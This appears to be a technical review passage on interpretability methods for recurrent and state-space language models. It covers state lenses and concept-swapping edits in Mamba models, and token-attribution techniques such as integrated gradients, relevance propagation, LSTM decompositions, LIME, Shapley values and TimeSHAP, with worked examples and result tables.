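Wang and Reid also followed single concepts through a text. One prompt was "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with". In layer 28 of Mamba-2, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the last token. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place at the end. Another of their examples contradicts the idea that the state stores concepts until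 the residual stream uses them. On a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" appeared late in the residual stream and never reached the state lens's top 100, yet Mamba-2 answered correctly.

To get a count that didn't depend on selected prompts, they gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words the state lens ranked in its top five in at least one layer. Near the end of the list, the average was 7.5 words for Mamba-1 and 6.7 for Mamba-2. The Mamba-1 average had been only 0.3 when they read a small subset of its layers, so the count depends heavily on which layers are read. It also doesn't measure memory capacity, because a lens shows only what the state inclines the model to output. A trained decoder can extract whatever the state still holds, and Hossain and colleagues' decoder recovered most of a 128-token text from a far smaller Mamba.

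### From readable to used

Showing that a network uses a concept requires an intervention, as with the sentiment unit. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of two lens directions in the residual stream. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" in the question about legs, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the correct new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

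To test the weakness of probes further, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe direction for each unspoken concept in 90 two-step questions and split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they also held the lens part at its original value. Most of what the probe measured therefore had little direct effect on the answer.

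Whether a model uses a readable concept can also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever they asked. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when they asked for the passage's language or for a famous author who wrote in it. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. A concept's absence from a readout also doesn't prove that the model isn't using the information. The model broke lines at about the right width although no number appeared in the lens.

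Wang and Reid made similar edits in recurrent models. Besides the swap, they tried a version that always pushes towards the new concept. If $x$ is the state or residual-stream vector, and $a$ and $b$ are the lens directions for the old and new concepts, scaled to length 1, the edit is

$$x' = x + |x^\top a|\,(b - a)$$

A swap can backfire if the vector already contains more of the new concept than of the old one, because it then moves the vector away from the target. The absolute value in the formula prevents this. (Other ways of steering by editing states come later.)

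They tested whether the edits could change what a model names and also what it works out. In the naming test, a model about to answer "Name a country" with "Canada" had to place "Brazil" among its top five next words. In the two-step test, it had to give the answer that follows from the new concept. The counts below are for edits to the state and residual stream together:

| Model | Naming: swap | Naming: push | Two-step: swap | Two-step: push |
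|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 85 of 446 | 426 of 446 | 6 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 114 of 335 | 333 of 335 | 7 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 207 of 728 | 677 of 728 | 6 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 130 of 621 | 621 of 621 | 15 of 90 | 1 of 90 |

The push nearly always changed the concept the model named, but almost never led it to work out the answer that followed from the new concept. When Wang and Reid replaced Einstein with Newton in a question about the scientist's first name, all four models answered "Newton" instead of "Isaac". Mamba-3 output the new concept itself in 74 of the 90 two-step trials.

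A lens direction is defined as one that tends to make the model say a certain word, so the naming results are weaker evidence than they seem. They do show that the state can influence the output. Pushing Mamba-2's state alone along lens directions succeeded in 258 of 335 trials, while pushes of the same size in random directions never succeeded. The two-step test is more demanding because the model has to use the concept. But these models are poor at such questions. Mamba-2 answered only 25 of the 90 correctly without any edit, so many trials would probably have failed however good the edit was.

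A failed edit doesn't prove that a concept is unused either, because the result depends on the edit. Wang and Reid got the requested answer from Mamba-3 in 16 trials when they pushed only its state, but in none when they also pushed the residual stream. On Nemotron, the same formula without the absolute value succeeded in 31 trials.

Removing concepts showed the clearest gap between what the lens can read in the state and what the model uses. Wang and Reid deleted up to ten of the most active lens directions from Mamba-2's state, at every token and in 33 middle layers. All 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. The model may have relied on copies of these concepts in the residual stream, or on parts of the state that the lens can't read. Either way, a lens can find "Seattle" in Mamba-2's state even if the answer "Canada" doesn't depend on it.

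## Token importance traced back through the network

Token-importance methods are used to find which input words produced the output, since reading a hidden state doesn't show this. Some calculate it from the network's own weights, gates and states, working backwards from the output, while others remove or mask words and measure what changes.

Tracing importance backwards is hardest where the network multiplies two numbers, as it does at every gate, because both numbers contribute to the result. Suppose an LSTM reads the three-word review "good but slow", and its output depends on one cell-state unit. The words add +0.8, 0 and −0.9 to the unit, where each amount is the input gate times the candidate. The forget gate is 0.3 at "but" and 0.9 at "slow". The output gate and output weight are both 1, so the review's score is the tanh of the unit's final value.

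The unit goes from 0.8 to 0.24 and then to −0.684, giving a score of −0.594. Without "but", it would end at −0.18, giving a score of −0.178. "But" therefore makes the score much more negative, even though it adds nothing to the unit.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training relies on, gives the gradients for all input numbers. Let $F(x)$ be the network's score for one class and $x_{t,d}$ coordinate $d$ of the vector for token $t$. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) borrowed gradient saliency from research on images. Close to a given input, the score is roughly a weighted sum of the coordinates with the gradients as weights, so a large gradient marks a coordinate to which the score is sensitive. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017),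 in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, squared the gradients and added them up to get one number per word:

$$\text{saliency}_t = \sum_d \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,d}}\right)^2$$

Squaring removes the sign, so a word that counts against a label can score as high as one that supports it. When Arras and colleagues ranked the words in 2,210 film-review sentences by their saliency for the label "very positive", the top ten included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully".

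Multiplying each gradient by its input keeps the sign:

$$\text{gradient} \times \text{input}_t = \sum_d x_{t,d}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,d}}$$

In a linear model, these products are the terms that add up to the score. If we treat the gates as fixed numbers and the writes as the inputs, the method gives "good" 0.140 and "slow" −0.582 in the three-word review. These values add up to −0.443 instead of −0.594 because the tanh curve is flattening at the unit's final value.

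Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give an extreme case in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so a gradient method assigns $x$ no importance, even though $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

Gates have flat regions too. The slope of the logistic function is $f(1-f)$ when its value is $f$, which gives 0.21 for a forget gate of 0.3 but only about 0.01 for a forget gate of 0.01. If "but" erased the unit almost completely, it would have a larger effect on the score and a smaller gradient.

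Gradients also fade with distance. In a plain recurrent network, the effect of an early hidden state on the last one is a product with one factor per step:

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_t} = \prod_{k=T}^{t+1} \mathrm{diag}(1 - h_k^2)\,U$$

The numbers $1 - h_k^2$ are never above 1, so the product usually shrinks towards zero unless the weights $U$ enlarge it, in which case it can explode. Along an LSTM's cell state, each step multiplies by the forget gate instead. This product tends to shrink more slowly, but a forget gate of 0.9 at every step still leaves a factor of only about 0.00003 after 100 words. In a state-space model, the product of the $A_t$ has the same effect.

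A gradient that fades on the way back to a word can still be faithful, because the network may have lost the information about that word. But a score can mislead if it measures influence on the wrong quantity. In *X-VMamba*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) first measured how strongly each image patch affected the final state of a Mamba image classifier. The scores were concentrated in the corners, where the model's scanning paths begin and end. Because the classifier averages the outputs of all steps rather than using only the final state, they rejected this pattern as an artefact and measured influence on the average instead.

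### Integrated gradients and the baseline input

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with flat regions by adding up gradients along a whole path. They choose a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, move in a straight line from it to the real input $x$, and average the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d} = (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha$$

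For the function above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives $x$ a credit of 1, which is the whole change in the output. This holds generally and is called completeness:

$$\sum_{t,d} \mathrm{IG}_{t,d} = F(x) - F(x')$$

In practice, a sum over points on the path approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct one, and they advise users to check this. For an LSTM translation system they needed 100 to 1,000 points because the network was highly nonlinear. The resulting scores made sense, with the German "und" depending mostly on "and" and "morgen" mostly on "morning".

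Because of completeness, the scores explain only the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline. The usual baseline for images is a black picture, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues set every word vector to zero, which corresponds to no real word, and argue that this works because training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, instead used a sequence of full stops, after long experimentation and advice from the method's inventors. They also had to rescale the scores for each review, and numerical problems still made about 6% of their restaurant reviews unusable.

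Completeness also doesn't determine how to divide the total among the inputs. For example, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ rises from 0 to 1 when its inputs move from a baseline of zero to $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller input along the path. The Shapley value, which switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over all orders, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers seems somewhat subjective.

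Proponents of integrated gradients defend its straight-line path from baseline to input because it treats interchangeable inputs equally. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), any other path between the two keeps completeness and the method's other basic properties, but may lose this symmetry. The original integrated gradients paper claimed that only the straight line has the symmetry property. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they repair the claims by adding further conditions. The mathematical case for integrated gradients as the unique method therefore depends on accepting those conditions.

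### Relevance propagation and the rule for gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score itself back through the network, layer by layer. It starts by setting the output's relevance to $F(x)$. If a unit $j$ has the value $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, each lower unit $i$ receives a share of its relevance $R_j$ in proportion to what it put in:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

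A small constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. The bias $b_j$ either absorbs its share of the relevance or returns it to the inputs. Returning it keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer, which is called conservation. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) explains that relevance passes unchanged through functions such as tanh.

This rule divides sums, but an LSTM also multiplies. For a product $z_j = z_g z_s$ of a gate and a signal, Arras and colleagues give the gate nothing and the signal everything:

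$$R_g = 0, \qquad R_s = R_j$$

They reason that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, where it determines the size of the product and so how much relevance the product receives from above. In the three-word review, this gives "good" 0.188, "but" 0 and "slow" −0.782, which add up to −0.594. "But" scores 0 even though it erased the praise. Integrated gradients gives the same numbers if the gates are held fixed and the baseline's writes are zero.

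Conservation doesn't require this rule, because giving the gate half would also conserve the total. Integrated gradients splits a product equally between its two factors when both start from zero. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* mentions another rule, proposed by Ding and colleagues.

In a real LSTM, words like "but" and "not" also write to some units, so they receive relevance. Arras and colleagues found that the sign of this relevance depended on the words that followed. For the label "very negative", "not" had positive relevance before "worth" or "funny", while negations had negative relevance before "waste" or "horrible". Their ranking of words for "very positive" was also much more sensible than the one from squared gradients. It put "funnier", "charm" and "polished" at the top and "wrong", "n't" and "forgettable" at the bottom, although "wall" and "screen" were also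 in the top ten. It is hard to know whether such oddities come from the method or from the network, which classified only 46.3% of sentences correctly on the five-class task.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different scores for two networks that produce the same output for every input, which makes the scores depend on details of the implementation. This objection is strong if the aim is to explain how the output depends on the input, but weaker if the aim is to explain what a particular network computes, because two networks can compute the same output in different ways.

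### Why Mamba needs rules of its own

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, began with gradient times input, which is equivalent to a basic form of relevance propagation, and looked for the places in Mamba where it breaks conservation. They found three:

| Part of Mamba | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU activation, $y = x\,\sigma(x)$ | The slope of $\sigma(x)$ adds an extra term | Treat $\sigma(x)$ as a constant |
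| State update, $s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t$ | $A_t$, $B_t$ and the output coefficient $C_t$ also depend on the input, which adds extra terms | Treat all three as constants |
| Output gate, $y = z_A z_B$ | Each factor receives the full credit, so the total doubles | Treat half of the product as a constant |

With these repairs, one ordinary backward pass produces the scores. Unlike the LSTM rule, the rule for the output gate splits credit evenly between the gate's two factors. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried giving all the credit to one factor, which worked less well.

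Because the repair to the state update treats $A_t$ as a constant, a word such as "but" gets no credit for making the layer forget. Yet this repair mattered most. On film reviews, leaving it out cut the method's score in a word-removal test from 1.978 to 0.577, while leaving out either of the other two repairs kept the score above 1.7. The gradients through $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ would have included the credit for forgetting, but they seem to have added more noise than information. In the largest model tested, with 2.8 billion parameters, plain gradient times input did no better on these reviews than a random ranking.

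Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the method to see how far back in a text tokens still affect a small Mamba model's output. They gave the model 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens and had it generate ten more tokens for each. Most of the relevant tokens were among the last few, but others were spread over the whole text. When the model generated 1972 as the year of an album, for instance, the relevant tokens included dates mentioned much earlier.

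The method is still in use. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) compared the method's maps for a Mamba model that processes images with records of where people looked. On natural images, the two covered almost the same areas, but their intensities showed almost no linear correlation. This comparison tests the maps' plausibility, not their faithfulness, because a network need not use the parts of a picture that people look at.

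### Two ways to split an LSTM's output by word

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, used the LSTM's own equations to divide its output among the words. The score for a class is $F = W h_T$, where $W$ is the row of output weights for that class and $h_T = o_T \odot \tanh(c_T)$. Their first method measures how much the cell state changed at each word. Because $c_0 = 0$, the changes add up to the final value:

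$$F = \sum_{j=1}^{T} W\big(o_T \odot (\tanh c_j - \tanh c_{j-1})\big)$$

Each term is the cell-difference score of word $j$. It ignores what happens to the word's contribution afterwards, when later forget gates may erase it. The second method therefore first expands the cell state into what remains of each write at the end:

$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} e_j, \qquad e_j = \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Big) \odot i_j \odot \tilde c_j$$

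It then adds these remainders one by one, in reading order, and measures how much each of them changes the tanh:

$$F = \sum_{j=1}^{T} W\Big(o_T \odot \Big[\tanh\Big(\sum_{k \le j} e_k\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{k < j} e_k\Big)\Big]\Big)$$

These terms are the additive scores. (Murdoch and Szlam put both kinds into exponentials, so that the scores multiply and a score of 1 means no effect.) For the three-word review, the remainders are 0.216, 0 and −0.9, and the methods give:

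| Method | "good" | "but" | "slow" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell differences | 0.664 | −0.429 | −0.830 | −0.594 |
| Additive | 0.213 | 0 | −0.807 | −0.594 |

Both divisions are exact, yet they differ on whether "but" mattered. Cell differences give it a score of −0.429, close to the −0.416 by which its presence changed the overall score. However, they also give "good" 0.664, as if all the praise had remained. The additive version counts only the praise left at the end, so there is no loss to attribute to "but". The additive scores are better for showing what remained in the memory, and the cell differences are better for showing why so little remained.

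The additive scores have two further limits. First, they depend on the order of the sum, so adding the remainders from last to first would give "slow" −0.716 and "good" 0.122. Second, if "extremely" strengthens a real LSTM's response to "slow", the extra effect goes into the score for "slow".

### A classifier made of phrases

To check that the scores carry useful information, Murdoch and Szlam turned them into a simple classifier. They multiplied the exponential scores of the words in a phrase, averaged the result over all occurrences of the phrase, and divided the average for one class by the average for the other. A high ratio means the phrase consistently pushes the LSTM towards the first class. To limit the search, they considered only phrases in which every word scored above 1.1. The classifier goes through the phrases ranked by this ratio and returns the class of the first one that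 appears in the text.

They tested it on Yelp restaurant reviews, on single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) and on WikiMovies, a set of questions about films with Wikipedia articles that contain the answers. For WikiMovies, the LSTM read the question before the article, and the phrases had a slot for the answer, as in "written by" followed by any name. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

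| Source of the phrases | Yelp | Stanford Sentiment | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive scores | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Cell differences | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |
| The LSTM itself | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |

According to the paper's text, the additive scores equal or outperform the cell differences, but on Stanford Sentiment they do slightly worse. The 1.2-point gap amounts to about 22 of the 1,821 test sentences, so it may be due to chance. Text length could explain why the additive scores are clearly ahead only on other data. Yelp reviews average 160 words, which gives the forget gates more time to erase early contributions that cell differences still count in full.

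An accuracy of 86.5% on Yelp is impressive for a list of phrases, but it doesn't measure fidelity, which is how often the classifier agrees with the LSTM. With two classes, a classifier that is right 86.5% of the time and an LSTM that is right 95.3% of the time could agree on anywhere from about 82% to 91% of examples.

The list of phrases misclassifies some reviews that the LSTM gets right. It marks "gets the job done" as positive, but one review used the phrase as faint praise for "a sleepy afternoon rental". It marks "mess" as negative, even in a review that called a film a gorgeous and mind-blowing mess. The LSTM must therefore use context that a list of fixed phrases can't express.

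### Scores for phrases and combinations

Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues published in 2018, asks what a phrase contributes by itself. It splits every state into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

Here $\beta$ comes only from the chosen phrase, and $\gamma$ covers everything that involves other words. Splitting the states requires dividing each gate into shares for the current word, the two parts of the previous state and the constant. Multiplying these shares out gives many small products. A product goes into $\beta$ only if everything in it comes from the phrase or the constants, and $\gamma$ gets the rest. For the final tanh, the method averages the phrase's effect with and without the other words:

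$$\beta' = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(\beta + \gamma) - \tanh(\gamma)\big] + \tfrac12\tanh(\beta)$$

The phrase's score is $W\beta_T$.

This finally accounts for the effect of "but". Suppose that in the three-word review the forget gate's constant alone would set the gate to 0.9, and that "but" lowers it by 0.6. "Good" alone leaves 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648 in the unit at the end, because the effect of "but" on the gate is not counted as part of its contribution. "But" alone leaves 0. The phrase "good but" leaves 0.216, which is 0.432 lower than the sum of the two words' separate contributions, and this difference is their interaction score.

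Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on sentiment. In "used to be my favorite", earlier methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative, while contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. They also looked for film reviews in which a third to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive passages. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74 on a measure of how well each method separates positive from negative passages, where 1 is perfect, and the next best method, gradient times input, scored 0.61. The advantage was smaller for single words. On film reviews, contextual decomposition's scores correlated best with the weights of a simple word-based classifier (0.76 against 0.72 for integrated gradients), but on Yelp the 2017 additive scores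 correlated better (0.56 against 0.52).

These tests compare the scores with human labels or with another model, so they mostly measure plausibility. A negative score for "favorite" may be correct, since the word may well lower the LSTM's output when it follows "used to be". Contextual decomposition instead estimates the word's effect apart from its context.

*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that this separation is only approximate, and that the division of credit between the phrase and its interactions is uncertain. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, trace one cause of the incomplete separation to the formula for $\beta'$, which still contains $\gamma$, so a phrase's score changes with the words around it. In the three-word review, the change is small. "Slow" scores −0.762 in the full review and −0.756 without "but".

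Jin and colleagues propose that a phrase's own importance should be an average over contexts:

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[F(x) - F(x \text{ without } p) \mid x \text{ contains } p\big]$$

Few phrases occur often enough in real data to calculate this average directly, so they use a language model to generate different neighbouring words. One of their two algorithms adds this averaging to contextual decomposition, and the other masks the phrase in each generated context. Scoring words, then phrases, then clauses produces a tree that shows where a combination differs from the sum of its parts, as "not interesting" does. In their tests with people and automatic measures, both algorithms did better than contextual decomposition, on LSTMs and on the transformer BERT.

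Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, offer phrase scores that need only a single forward pass. Their method, REAT, assumes that every recurrent network keeps a fraction $\alpha_t$ of its old hidden state and adds something new. The new part is $n_t = h_t - \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1}$, and the score of word $t$ counts what all later forgetting leaves of it:

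$$S_t = W\,(\alpha_T \odot \cdots \odot \alpha_{t+1} \odot n_t)$$

The assumption holds exactly for the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which is simpler than the LSTM and has no separate cell state. For an LSTM, REAT uses $\alpha_t = f_t \odot o_t / o_{t-1}$, which ignores the tanh between cell state and hidden state. In the three-word review, this gives scores of 0.179 for "good", 0.033 for "but" and −0.806 for "slow". The score for "but" comes entirely from the approximation.

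REAT's score for a phrase is exactly the sum of its words' scores, because the intermediate states cancel when the word scores are added. Unlike contextual decomposition, REAT therefore can't reveal interactions between the words in a phrase, although Du and colleagues present its phrase scores as a way to capture combinations such as "not dislike".

REAT still helped find a fault in an LSTM. The network classified a sentence calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with 99.97% confidence, and "terribly" had the highest score for that label. Du and colleagues then compared the scores of "terribly" and "terrible" across the data and found that both consistently counted as negative. They suspect the network never learned that "terribly" can mean "extremely", because its word vectors were frozen and the training data contained few examples.

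### Large language models and long answers

Transformers have no forget gates, so decompositions built on them don't apply. Gradients do, but they still miss effects in flat regions. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three measurements for each input token $i$ and the next token that the model predicts. With the default weights, the score is

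$$\text{score}_i = M_i\left(\tfrac12 S_i + \tfrac12 K_i\right)$$

$M_i$ estimates how much of the attention leading to the prediction comes from token $i$, accounting for the size of the vectors that attention passes on. $S_i$ measures curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the token's vector changes. $K_i$ measures how much masking the token shifts the predicted probabilities, so HETA is partly a removal method.

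The curvature term can detect an effect where the gradient is zero, for instance at a local minimum. Where the function is flat, as in the example with $x = 2$, the curvature is zero too, and only the masking term detects the effect. All three quantities are non-negative, so HETA can't show whether a token made the prediction more or less likely.

Pramanik and colleagues report large gains over nine other methods. On one test of long-range dependence with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 and the runner-up 2.05. This test measures how the output shifts when the input is disturbed according to the scores. HETA's masking term already calculates something close to this, so HETA has an advantage by design. Another test joined a passage from a story to a passage that answers a science question, and checked whether the scores favoured the science passage. HETA again came first,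 scoring 4.80 on GPT-J against 3.60 for the next method. But the paper defines the scores over each text as adding up to 1, so this measure can't exceed 1 for a method without negative scores. The figures must be on some other scale, and only the ranking is informative.

HETA also requires a lot of computation. To run it on a model with 70 billion parameters, Pramanik and colleagues used an approximation, worked in windows of 512 tokens and calculated curvature only in the last six layers.

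Current models often write many intermediate steps before an answer, so a score for one predicted token leaves out much of how they work. Most earlier methods score the prompt separately for each token of the answer and add up the results. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that this ignores the influence of the model's own earlier text. Suppose a model gets a list of prices and a discount, writes down the subtotal, and then works out the final total. The total depends directly on the subtotal and the discount, so the direct scores for the prices in the prompt are close to zero.

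Their framework, CAGE, applies any token-importance method to every generated token, and includes the earlier generated tokens among the inputs. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that each generated token's incoming scores add up to 1. The resulting table $A$ describes a network of influences, and adding up all the paths through it gives the total influence:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

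In the example, suppose the subtotal depends 90% on the prices and 10% on the discount, and the total depends 80% on the subtotal and 20% on the discount. The prices then receive 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the credit for the total, and the discount receives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with five direct methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. CAGE improved on them by up to 40% on average, and by 134% in the largest single case. They describe CAGE as an abstraction, not a direct account of the model's internal computation. They removed negative scores because these made the totals unstable, but as a result, a token that makes something less likely, as "but" or "not" often does, can drop out of the graph. The scaling also passes all the credit for each generated token back to earlier text, so even if the model recalls a fact from training, CAGE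 divides the credit for it among the words of the prompt.

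## Token importance measured by removing or masking tokens

Gradients, relevance propagation and the LSTM decompositions all use a network's weights or internal states. An analyst often has access to neither, because a company offers the network only as a service that returns an output for each input. The analyst can still change the input and see how the output changes. Most methods of this kind don't depend on the architecture, so they work on LSTMs, Mamba models and transformers.

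### Removing one token

The simplest method deletes one token, runs the network again and records the difference:

$$\text{removal}_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ without token } i)$$

This takes $n+1$ runs for a text of $n$ tokens. It also works where the gradient is flat, because it compares a token's presence with its complete absence. For "but" in "good but slow", it gives the −0.416 calculated earlier.

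Removal has trouble with words that depend on each other. Suppose a sentiment network gives these scores:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| No words | 0 |
| "good" | +2 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "not good" | −1.5 |

Removing "good" from "not good" moves the score from −1.5 to −0.5, so "good" gets an importance of −1. Removing "not" leaves a score of +2, so "not" gets −3.5. The two add up to −4.5, three times the actual score, because each includes the whole effect of combining the words. But redundant words can get too little importance. If a review contains both "excellent" and "superb" and either is enough for the top score, removing one changes nothing, so both get 0.

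### LIME

Removing several tokens at once can expose such dependencies. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, makes perhaps 5,000 copies of the text, each with a random set of words missing, and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs, in which $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing:

$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i, \qquad \text{minimising} \quad \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(F(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

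The weight $w_i$ is the word's importance. The factor $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ makes copies count for less the greater their distance $D$ from the original text, and $\sigma$ sets how fast their influence falls. To keep the result readable, LIME gives only a limited number of words a nonzero weight. The formula is a surrogate for the network near one input. (Surrogates for whole networks come later.)

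The choice of $\sigma$, which sets the closeness weights, can change whether "good" gets a positive or negative score. If the formula is fitted to the four texts above with equal weights, "good" gets +0.5 and "not" gets −2. If a copy's weight halves with each missing word, "good" gets 0 and "not" gets −2.5. If distant copies have almost no weight, the scores approach the removal scores of −1 and −3.5.

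Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula if the network is very nonlinear even close to the input. LIME can at least measure how well the formula fits the sampled copies and show the user the result. Its standard version for text also keeps or removes all occurrences of a word together, so it cannot remove one "not" and keep another. Removing the word at each position separately makes more sense for a network that reads in order.

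Even a rough list of words can expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

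### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a reward among players who earned it together. Here the tokens are the players and the output is the reward. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens and $F(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present, token $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big]$$

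The fraction is the share of all token orders in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before token $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change when token $i$ is added to the tokens before it, taken over all orders.

The two words can be switched on in either order, though the text always reads "not good". "Good" changes the score by +2 if it is switched on first and by −1 if it is switched on second, which averages to +0.5. "Not" changes it by −0.5 if it is first and by −3.5 if it is second, which averages to −2. The two averages add up to −1.5, the score to be explained.

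*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that Shapley values are the only additive division of a prediction among tokens with three properties. As with integrated gradients, the scores sum to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for a baseline, which here is an empty input. A token that is already missing gets a score of 0. If a network changes so that a token contributes at least as much as before, whichever other tokens are present, the token's score doesn't fall.

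These properties make the division fair, but a token's share doesn't predict how the score changes when that token is added or removed. Adding "good" doesn't change the score by 0.5 in any context. The removal score of −1 gives the effect of deleting "good" from this text, while the Shapley value is better for dividing up the score.

Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's regression gives Shapley values if its closeness weights are replaced. In their version, Kernel SHAP, a copy that keeps $k$ of the $n$ tokens gets the weight

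$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

This weight doesn't require choosing a $\sigma$. It is infinite for the full text and the empty one, so the formula must match the network exactly on both. Among the other copies, those with almost all or almost none of their tokens get the most weight.

### Event histories and TimeSHAP

Sequences make these calculations harder. The number of subsets doubles with each token, so a text of 20 tokens has over a million. In a recurrent network, changing an early token also changes every later hidden state, so the network has to process the rest of the sequence again. Deleting an item moves all later items one step earlier, which matters for sensor data, so methods for time series usually replace the value instead.

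A careless use of Kernel SHAP changes only the latest input and keeps the old hidden state, which avoids rerunning the network over the whole sequence. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) point out in *TimeSHAP* that this gives all the credit to the latest input. Treating the hidden state as an extra feature gives some credit to the past, but doesn't show which past events were responsible. TimeSHAP instead changes inputs throughout the sequence and reruns the network.

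The input is a table with a row for each feature, such as the amount or location, and a column for each event. TimeSHAP scores an event by replacing that event's column with average values from the training data. It scores a feature by replacing that feature's row in the same way, so the feature is missing from every event. It can also score single cells, such as the amount of the latest payment.

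To limit the number of subsets, TimeSHAP merges old events. It splits the history into an old part and a recent part and computes exact Shapley values for the two, which takes only four model runs. The recent part starts with the latest event and grows backwards until the old part's Shapley value falls below a threshold. TimeSHAP then treats the old part as one event. It can therefore miss two old events with large but opposite effects, because their effects cancel out.

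TimeSHAP scores a cell individually only if it belongs to both an important event and an important feature, and it groups the remaining cells. In a table of 60 events and 10 features, with two important events and three important features, this leaves 13 items to score instead of 600.

Bento and colleagues tested this on a GRU that detects when a criminal has taken over a bank account. They allowed 32,000 subsets per explanation, enough for exact values on sequences of up to about 15 events. On 1,000 sequences that the network had flagged, merging had these effects:

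| | Full history | Old events merged |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of events to score | 138.5 | 14 |
| Sequences with exact values possible | 10% | 58.3% |
| Standard deviation over ten runs, relative to the mean | 1.71 | 0.98 |

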